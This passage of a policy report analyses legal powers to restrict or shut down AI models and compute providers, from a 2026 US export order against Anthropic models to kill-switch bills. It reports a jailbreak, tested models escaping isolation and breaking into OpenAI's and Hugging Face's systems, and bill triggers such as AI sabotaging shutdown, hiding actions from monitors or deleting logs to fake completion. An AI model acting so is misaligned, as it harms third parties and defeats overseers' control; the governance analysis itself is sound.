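Supporters of the order described a more serious fault and a less cooperative company. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own risk evaluation, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

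Anthropic's tests are the most detailed public evidence, though Anthropic also has the most to gain from them. If they are right, the shutdown took little away from attackers. However, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using the same abilities. An official who had just learned that those safeguards could fail might reasonably have wanted to check them before letting the public keep using the model. That is a decent argument for a pause of a few days, but a weak one for an indefinite ban on all foreigners.

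Critics also suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable abilities. On 27 August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally and had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

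That ruling concerned the Pentagon's measures, not the Commerce Department's order. Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic was not the only target. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials asked OpenAI at about the same time to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That was a request, though, whereas Anthropic received an order with a threat of prosecution. The charge of retaliation is plausible but unproven, and a private letter with no published criteria makes it very hard to settle.

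Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June what criteria he had used. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 Act, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters, unlike licence decisions, do not need sign-off from other departments. One department could therefore withdraw a product used by millions of people without any other department's agreement.

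### How access returned

The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He cited "significant progress" in the talks but did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

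By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. The classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research.

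No statute required these concessions. The department obtained them through daily negotiations while two of Anthropic's most valuable products were offline. Lutnick also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Kessler later told Congress that AI companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for releasing new models.

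### Why a rule about some users stopped everyone

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government never ordered a general shutdown. American citizens could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users, and the order left it no time to build a system that could.

Asking each customer for a passport would not have fully solved the problem, because many companies build AI models into their own software, which sends requests automatically. An American firm could pass on a foreign employee's question without Anthropic knowing who asked it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for such indirect connections in their own systems.

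The same thing could happen to a compute provider. If a regulator orders a cloud company to cut off a certain group of customers, a company that has already checked identities can disconnect that group and keep serving everyone else. Know-your-customer checks therefore protect lawful customers from losing service because of an order aimed at others, which is a good argument for the checks even if they catch few offenders. They should also be easier for compute than for a chatbot, because very few customers rent tens of thousands of chips, whereas Anthropic described its recalled model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

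One customer, the American firm Legion LegalTech, which has developers in Canada, sued the government over the damage on 23 June and asked a court to cancel the order, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department lifted the controls a week later.

### Whether the order bound the cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. On the night of the order, Amazon told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. The notice, preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), did not mention any government order to Amazon itself, and Lutnick had addressed his letter only to Anthropic.

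Still, the cloud companies probably could not legally have kept serving foreign customers. American export rules forbid anyone to deal in a controlled item while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen. If providing access to the models counted as exporting them, Amazon would have risked penalties by continuing to serve those customers once it knew about the letter, and it did not continue.

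One letter to Anthropic was enough to remove the models from several companies' services, but this would not have worked for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Whether using a model is an export

When a person uses Fable 5, their request goes over the internet to a server that Anthropic controls, and the model produces an answer there. The order depended on the idea that Anthropic exports something, which is doubtful because the weights stay where they are.

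Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model is not a release, because the user never sees its weights or source code. The regulations do not treat sharing object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) with a foreigner as a release, although engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. So the possibility of extracting something valuable does not seem to be enough to make something a release.

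The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer which helps someone build a cyberweapon might be controlled technology. That argument would support an order to block dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block them.

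The department's long-standing position on remote access, which Mayer Brown traces to three advisory opinions, also counts against the order. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The department did not change its position for chips until November, five months after the Anthropic order.

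Compute providers are in a different legal position because export law clearly covers chips, which are physical goods. The department can refuse a licence for chips going to a data centre abroad. It has no similar power over an American data centre that serves only American customers, since nothing crosses a border and no foreigner receives anything.

### Other American powers

The US Commerce Department's harshest export penalty is a denial order, which bars a company from transactions involving controlled American goods or technology. In April 2018 the department imposed one on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month, ZTE announced that its main business had stopped because it could no longer buy American parts. The department lifted the order in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and placed another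 $400 million in escrow.

An order like the one against ZTE would also hurt a foreign cloud company that depended on American chips, but more slowly. ZTE needed parts for every phone it made. A data centre can keep running the chips it already has, so the order would mainly prevent expansion and repairs. Such orders punish violations of export law, so they could not be used against a provider for ignoring an unrelated rule on AI.

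Emergency economic powers can stop a provider's business more directly. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the President can declare an emergency over a foreign threat, then freeze property and prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used this law to sanction the Russian hosting providers Zservers and Aeza and to restrict sales of some cloud-based software to Russia, so the law can apply to online services.

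The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a foreign element, so it normally wouldn't cover an American company that rents chips to American customers, however many AI rules the company broke. The Act also protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Courts blocked the 2020 attempt to prohibit dealings with TikTok because it exceeded the powers the Act grants.

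Executive Order 13873, issued in 2019 under the same law, covers technology that foreign adversaries supply to Americans. The Commerce Department used it in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. The department could perhaps also use it against a Chinese cloud company with American customers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the 2019 order would have been a poor basis for the Anthropic order because it concerns technology coming into the country.

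Consumer law applies to domestic companies and does not require a foreign threat. The Federal Trade Commission used it to disconnect the hosting company Pricewert in 2009. In 2021 the agency made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models built from customers' pictures without proper consent. Both cases involved unfair or deceptive practices. A compute provider that falsely promised to check its customers might be guilty of deception, but one that openly refused probably would not.

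The Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to giving the government a power to shut down data centres. It lets the President close any "facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Lawyers could argue that a data centre fits that description, but nobody has tested this. Using a war power to enforce a rule that providers must check their customers would also be far out of proportion.

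### The European Union

The EU has the clearest legal power over a model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also demand milder measures, such as reducing a serious risk found in an evaluation. Before demanding any measure, it can open a discussion with the developer, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

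The Act describes these measures as requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. The fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. The provision applies to developers, not to the companies that rent out chips. Because the Commission cannot itself enter a data centre and disconnect a model, a developer willing to pay the fine could keep its model running for some time.

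European authorities had already restricted AI services under data protection law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, so OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access about four weeks later, after giving users more information and new ways to object. As in the Anthropic case, the developer could turn off access itself, so the authority did not have to take any servers offline. The authority issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, after the company replied that European law did not apply to it.

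The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity is the relevant law for compute providers, and it covers cloud companies and data centre operators. National authorities can inspect a large provider, give it binding instructions and fine it. If it misses a final deadline for fixing its failings, they can temporarily suspend a certification or authorisation for some or all of its services, or ask a court or other responsible body to do so. They can also seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from management duties.

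The directive's power to suspend a provider's authorisation may achieve little in practice, because cloud companies generally do not need an official authorisation to operate in the EU and so may have none to suspend. Banning the chief executive could put more pressure on the company, but every customer would stay connected. The directive's penalties are for poor security and unreported incidents, so a provider with excellent security would not violate it by refusing to check its customers for AI purposes. Data centres that a company runs only for itself fall outside the directive's definition of a data centre service, which could exclude some developers that supply their own compute.

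### The United Kingdom

Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 similarly contain no ordinary procedure for closing a cloud company. They require larger cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The Information Commissioner can order a company to correct its failings and can fine it up to £17 million.

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to extend these duties to data centres. As introduced, it would cover most data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. A large AI cluster uses far more power than either threshold, so the bill would include developers that own their data centres, which is an advantage over the EU directive.

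The bill would also let ministers give regulated companies binding directions when a security problem threatens national security. Companies that disobeyed could be fined up to 10% of worldwide revenue. A minister might conceivably use this power to make a company disconnect a compromised system. But the threat would have to come from a weakness in the company's networks or computers, and a breach of an AI access policy would not normally involve one. Ofcom's court orders against online services, described earlier, could restrict a chatbot that exposes users to illegal content, but they would not stop a training run.

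### China

Chinese authorities have the widest range of ordinary administrative powers. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, they can order a company to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it. In 2024, internet regulators in Chongqing made an AI writing website stop generating text for 15 days because it had produced prohibited content.

The Cybersecurity Law goes further, allowing authorities to suspend a network operator's business, close its website or revoke its licence. They can do so if the operator fails to establish users' real identities before providing certain services, including network access, and refuses to correct the failure. Among existing laws, this comes closest to shutting down a provider for ignoring a customer check, although its purpose is to control online activity, not dangerous AI training.

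Licensing strengthens the threat of a shutdown. A company needs a telecoms licence to sell data centre or cloud services in China, so revoking the licence makes the whole business illegal. European authorities lack this advantage under NIS2 because they usually have not licensed the provider.

China has also closed large computing sites by cutting their power. In June 2021, Sichuan province told electricity companies to stop supplying 26 suspected Bitcoin mines (warehouses full of specialised computers), and other provinces took similar action. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of global Bitcoin mining fell from about a third in June to zero in July. By September it was back above 20%, apparently because some miners had continued in secret. The estimates rely partly on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so some may never have stopped. A cluster of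 30,000 AI chips would be harder to hide than a small mine, but the episode suggests that cutting power to known sites does not stop people using smaller ones.

### Planning and environmental law

Local authorities and courts stop data centres more often than AI regulators do. In August 2025 a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning for Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres on more than 2,000 acres, because the county had not properly advertised its public hearing. The Dutch government stopped approving new very large data centres for nine months in 2022 while it wrote national rules. Around the same time, Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped offering connections to new data centres near Dublin because it feared electricity shortages.

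These powers can block an enormous amount of future compute without anyone having to prove anything about a model, but they are a poor way to enforce AI rules. A planning authority considers noise, water, land and electricity, and it lacks the information and expertise to judge whether a provider checks its customers. If officials used a water permit to punish a breach of an AI rule, a court could reasonably overturn the decision because they had used the power for the wrong purpose.

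Planning law also acts at the wrong time. Most planning decisions come before construction, often years before anyone knows which models will run in the building. Once a site is open, authorities tend to let it continue while they resolve a dispute. Starting in 2024, xAI ran gas turbines without air permits at its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. The county approved 15 of them in July 2025, and the data centre kept operating throughout the dispute. Planning law does not penalise a provider for breaking an AI rule in an approved building, yet a careful provider can lose its project because a hearing was badly advertised.

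### The powers compared

| Power | Target | Trigger | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "is informed" letter | A model or a shipment of chips | Risk that exports will harm national security | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026; chip sales to China |
| US denial order | A company's access to American goods and technology | Usually a violation of export law | ZTE, 2018 |
| US emergency powers and sanctions | A provider or service with a foreign connection | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Zservers and Aeza, 2025; Kaspersky, 2024 |
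| US consumer law | A model or a provider | Unfair or deceptive practices | Pricewert, 2009; Everalbum, 2021 |
| US Communications Act | Communications facilities, perhaps including data centres | War or the threat of war | None known against a data centre |
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model | Breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | No recall known |
| EU data protection law | A service's use of personal data | Breach of data protection rules | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023; DeepSeek, 2025 |
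| EU NIS2 Directive | A cloud company or data centre operator | Security failings that continue after a deadline | No suspension known over an AI rule |
| UK cybersecurity law | Cloud companies, and data centres under the 2025 bill | Security failings | No closure known |
| Chinese internet and telecoms law | A service or a provider's whole business | Breaches of content, identity or licensing rules | AI writing website in Chongqing, 2024 |
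| Chinese provincial power cuts | A computing site | Government policy against Bitcoin mining | Mines in Sichuan and other provinces, 2021 |
| Planning and environmental law | A data centre, usually before it opens | Land use, electricity, pollution or faulty procedure | Digital Gateway in Virginia, 2025 |

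## What new shutdown powers have been proposed?

Legislators wrote few of these existing laws with AI in mind, and politicians in California and Washington have since proposed powers specifically for AI. Most of the proposals target AI developers. The oldest, a 2024 California bill, also included duties for companies that run large computing clusters.

### California's first attempt

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have barred developers from releasing such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as an attack with mass casualties. It would also have required them to have a way to shut the model down.

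A separate part of the bill dealt with anyone who operated a computing cluster. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the compute for;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- repeat these checks each time the customer used that much compute again;
- log the internet addresses and times of access, and keep records of its compliance for seven years;
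- be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The final duty only required operators to be able to carry out a shutdown. The bill did not say when they had to do so or which official could order it, so an operator that had a working switch but refused to use it might not have violated any of these duties. The state's Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction or a fine, but fines for an operator were capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations.

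Under the bill's definition, a computing cluster also had to have a theoretical peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. That takes about 101,000 chips at the H100 speed used earlier, or about 51,000 at the roughly doubled speed the same chips reach with less precise numbers. The bill did not specify which speed counted. The 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could train a covered model, but its operator might have had none of these duties.

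Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law limited to the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction* quotes his objection that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of where the system was used or how risky that use was. He did not specifically object to the duties on computing clusters.

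His first reason applies to those duties too, since they would not have covered a dangerous model trained on a few hundred chips. His second reason hardly applies, because a cloud company cannot know how people will eventually use a model that its customer has not yet trained.

OpenAI had opposed the bill, preferring federal rules to differing state laws. After some amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, did not include the duties on computing clusters.

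### The AI Kill Switch Act

A federal proposal followed on 23 July 2026, when Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill's 13 July draft would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks.

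The bill applies to companies that operate a covered AI system, or a larger system that incorporates one, and offer that technology to others, for example through a hosted service. A company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue.

A system is covered if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The word "develop" may cover experiments done before the final training run, which SB 1047 left out. But a dollar limit allows more compute as prices fall. On the price assumptions used earlier, $100 million bought about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in 2024. If the cost per operation halves every two years, the same amount will buy twice as many operations two years later. Over the same period, at the lowest rate of progress Barnett cites, better algorithms would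 cut the compute needed for a given capability to a ninth.

2 × 3² = 18

A developer just under the limit could then build a model that would have needed 18 times the limit two years earlier. The drafters seem to have expected something like this, because the Secretary must update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary must consider the technology's capabilities, its bearing on national security, how companies release their model weights and the burden on small businesses.

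These updates must be issued as rules, so they would bind companies in a way that the "interpretive rules" in the Commerce Department's 2024 draft might not have. But federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments before finishing it, and few manage that in 90 days.

#### What a company would have to be able to do

Each covered company would need the technical ability to stop its model answering requests, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The list does not include stopping a training run, although "shut down" might cover it.

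The Secretary must also consider requiring a graduated response, with measures that match the severity and urgency of a credible risk. A company might begin by slowing the model's answers, reducing its compute or limiting users' access. It could then disable one dangerous capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It could move customers who depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. This would be a considerable improvement on the all-or-nothing result of the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

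#### When the Secretary could give an order

An emergency order requires a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first. The bill recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
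- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires that someone be harmed. An AI agent that deleted one log entry to make an unfinished task look complete might satisfy the third. Companies would have reason to worry about a power that is so easily triggered, but the order must be proportionate to the incident, so a deleted log entry should not lead to a shutdown.

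The requirement that an incident has already happened narrows the power. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the draft, a test result showing that a model could help to build a weapon would not be enough for an emergency order. The Secretary would have to wait until the model hid something, resisted control or hurt people.

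There is a good argument for writing the trigger into law. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should set off an emergency response, and no consistent approach among companies' safety frameworks. It also finds that detection relies mainly on the developers, with little independent checking. The bill does little about this. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is a long time if the system is still running.

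#### After the order

The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary then verifies compliance through an audit, an inspection or other means, and reports to Congress. Because the company keeps the weights, it can restore the model if the order was a mistake.

An appeal would not suspend the order. The company would have 48 hours after the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. A mistaken order could therefore keep a product offline for a week before the request for reconsideration was decided, and probably longer before a court ruled.

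Defying an emergency order carries a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations carry up to $2 million a day. The Secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either penalty. A minor violation or technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is a sensible allowance for software errors like the one that led to Apple's sanctions settlement.

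### Would the bill bind a cloud company?

Whether the bill applies to a company depends on what the company sells and on the word "operates", which the bill does not define. When Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, it plausibly operates a system that incorporates them, and it certainly offers them to third parties. The bill would probably apply if Amazon earned $500 million a year from those sales.

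SpaceX earns about $15 billion a year from leasing out Colossus 1, far above the limit. But in that arrangement SpaceX supplies the chips and Anthropic runs the models, and a company that only supplies hardware is not clearly covered, however large it is. Lieu's press release supports the narrower reading that only developers are covered, since it describes duties for "developers of the most powerful AI systems".

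The Secretary might try to add hosting companies through the yearly update of the definitions. A court could reasonably object that the power to update definitions does not let the Secretary regulate an industry that Congress left out.

This matters most when a developer refuses to obey. The bill lists cutting a system's compute among the possible measures, but the order goes to the company that operates the model, which may not control the chips. A developer willing to comply can use fewer chips, but if it refuses, the Secretary can impose penalties or ask the Attorney General to sue. A federal injunction also binds people who know about it and actively help the defendant disobey, so a judge might be able to stop a cloud company from keeping the model running. That would require a lawsuit, whereas a direct order to the cloud company could work within minutes.

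OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* treats "inference providers", meaning services that host and run AI models, as a separate group from developers, deployers and users. It recommends that governments require each group to secure the systems it controls. The recommendation concerns cybersecurity, but a shutdown law could use the same division to help close the gap. A company that rented out chips only for training would still not be an inference provider.

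### The Hugging Face breach

The bill followed an incident at Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities and had reduced some safeguards so the tests would show the full risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. In September, House members from both parties pressed their leaders to act on AI risks (Camden, 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*).

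The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to this breach. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses) or "other structured testing", and the models were being tested. If a model was unreleased, OpenAI could also have argued that it was not yet technology the company offered to anyone.

The exclusion can reasonably be read as ending when the models escaped, because the bill says that red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's computers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and an emergency is a bad time to argue about what it means. The exclusion has a good purpose, because developers would test their models less thoroughly if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order. A better version would exclude only what stays inside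 the test environment.

### California's second attempt

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to consult national experts and recommend changes to the law within two months (*Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The agencies had to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it worked. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that this revived part of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

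Newsom also asked whether companies should have to report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently disclosed. That would avoid the main weakness of the federal bill, under which the Hugging Face breach might not count. Regular verification is another advantage, because the federal bill requires an audit only after an order, so officials could discover in an emergency that a company's switch did not work.

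The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November, recommends an emergency power to shut down dangerous models. Orders would take effect immediately, and a court would review them afterwards. The state could intervene at several levels, including the compute on which a model runs, and internet and electricity companies would help carry out a shutdown.

The power is part of a broader plan described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set minimum standards for all AI developers, and independent testers would check their models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without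 human input.

The proposal improves on the AI Kill Switch Act by reaching models before their release, when they may already be dangerous and when compute providers have the most control. If a developer refuses to act, it would also let officials turn to the company that runs the chips, then to the companies that supply its network and power.

Cutting off network access or electricity is less precise, because the network or electricity company can usually only disconnect a whole site, including customers who have nothing to do with the emergency.

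Cutting the power may not work quickly. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that if American officials decided an AI system had escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. Officials might struggle to find the machines, and the law is unclear about who could give the order. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A site with its own gas turbines, like Colossus 1, could be even harder to turn off from outside.

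Colgan and colleagues, who published their study three weeks before California's report, complained that existing proposals concentrated on who should decide to stop a system and neglected how anyone would do it. California's report at least addresses the second problem by giving electricity companies a role. A law would still have to specify who contacts the data centre, who turns off the generators and how officials protect other customers. A shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on machines that officials can identify. In that scenario, Colgan and colleagues consider the grid a weak backstop and expect that officials would realistically have to go through the courts if companies did not act voluntarily.

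Supporters of immediate orders can point to how slowly Ofcom's court applications have moved. But a mistaken order would harm a company before any judge had seen the evidence. California's standards would apply to all developers, so the company might be much smaller than those covered by the federal bill and less able to survive a few weeks offline. It would help if orders lapsed after a short time unless a court confirmed them.

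When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said AI regulation should rest on empirical evidence. The R Street Institute accused him of abandoning that principle in an executive order he signed about 18 months later. The objection seems weaker against the shutdown proposal, because the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents happened after the veto. These incidents are evidence that models can escape their developers' controls, but they do not show that a state order would have stopped them sooner.

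The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would not have required model evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws.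 Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Going to court first can be quick. In the Pricewert case, a judge ordered the host's suppliers to disconnect it before the company had replied. The standard of proof is the greater obstacle. An official would have to show that the risk was both catastrophic and imminent, but a model can be very dangerous even when nobody knows when someone will misuse it. The evidence of a jailbreak behind the June order would probably not have met that standard.

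Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high standard after the June order, which no court had approved. It also held a similar view in 2024, when it asked California's legislators to limit enforcement under SB 1047 in cases where no harm had yet occurred. The argument for its position is that a government that can easily block models could use that power to punish a company it disliked, and Anthropic had reason to fear that. But if officials can use the power only when a catastrophe is imminent, they have very little time to act.

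### A provider that refuses

Suppose a customer is training a model on 30,000 rented chips. The unfinished model starts breaking into other companies' computers, and the cloud company refuses to stop the training.

Under SB 1047, the cluster might have been too small to be covered, and even if it was covered, the state would have had to ask a court to make the provider use its switch. The AI Kill Switch Act would help even less, because the customer is not yet selling the model and the provider does not clearly operate it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to go to court, where a judge might regard the break-ins as serious but not catastrophic. Only California's new proposal is designed to let officials intervene directly at the compute level.

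When a provider skips identity checks or keeps using an outdated threshold, there may be no dangerous model to shut down. SB 1047 would have punished missing checks with a fine rather than closure. The two federal proposals require an incident or an imminent catastrophe. California's power is for emergencies, and a missed identity check alone is hardly an emergency.

| Proposal | Trigger | Decision-maker | Party bound | Court review | Penalty |
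|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's cluster duties (vetoed in 2024) | A customer uses enough compute to train a covered model | Attorney General brings a case; a court decides | Operators of computing clusters | Before any penalty or injunction | Up to $50,000 at first; $10 million in total for related violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Companies that operate and sell access to large AI systems | After the order, on a petition within 60 days | Up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order; $2 million a day for other violations |
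| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | AI developers | Before the order | Contempt of court for defying the order |
| California's report (November 2026) | An emergency involving a dangerous model | State authorities | AI developers, with roles for compute, internet and electricity companies | After the order | For the legislature to set |

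## When is the threat of shutdown credible?

A threat of shutdown influences a provider only if the provider believes the regulator would carry it out. For most breaches, such as a missed identity check or an outdated threshold, a fine seems the natural penalty. But fines work poorly when disobeying is very profitable, and the largest providers would also be the hardest for a government to shut down.

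### Why penalise the provider at all

The law usually punishes the person who does something wrong, so it needs a reason to punish a compute provider for what its customers do. Legal scholars call a company a gatekeeper if it can prevent other people's misconduct by refusing to serve them. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) argued that making such companies liable makes sense only if penalties on the wrongdoers don't deter enough of them and the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier.

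Compute providers fit most of this description, at least when a customer wants so many connected chips that few other companies could supply them.

The weak point in applying gatekeeper theory here is its assumption that penalties on the wrongdoer are inadequate. A regulator can fine OpenAI or Anthropic directly, so it gains less by also making their cloud providers liable. It gains much more when the customer is a shell company or is beyond the reach of its courts. The theory therefore supports requiring cloud providers to identify their customers more strongly than it supports making them generally liable for what well-known customers do.

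### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). On this view, a penalty deters a company if

chance of paying the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose a provider rents out 30,000 H100 chips for the 97-day training run described earlier without checking the customer. At $5.60 per chip-hour, the order is worth about $390 million. If 30% of that is profit and a request for documents would have sent the customer elsewhere, the provider gains about $117 million by not asking. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have allowed a civil penalty of twice the transaction's value, or about $780 million. Even that penalty is a deterrent only if the provider thinks its chance of having to pay is above 15%.

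Enormous fines cannot fully make up for rare inspections, even though the formula seems to allow it and raising a fine costs far less than inspecting. A regulator cannot collect more than a company owns, and a small provider may have bought its chips with borrowed money. Extreme penalties for minor breaches also remove the reason to avoid serious ones. A provider that faces ruin for failing to check one customer loses nothing more by hiding the records and accepting ten more unchecked customers.

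### When paying is cheaper than obeying

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The quarter had 92 days, so:

$17 billion ÷ 92 ≈ $185 million a day

$20 million ÷ $185 million ≈ 11%

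The fine would more than quadruple Anthropic's operating loss, which was $567 million that quarter, or about $6 million a day. But a company deciding whether to obey would compare the fine with what it would lose by obeying.

Suppose an order covers a model that brings in 40% of Anthropic's revenue, or $74 million a day. Switching it off might save Anthropic a quarter of that amount, since it would still owe rent on most of its compute. Obeying would then cost about $55 million a day, while defying the order would cost $20 million a day. On the same assumptions, defying the order is cheaper for any model that brings in more than about 14% of revenue.

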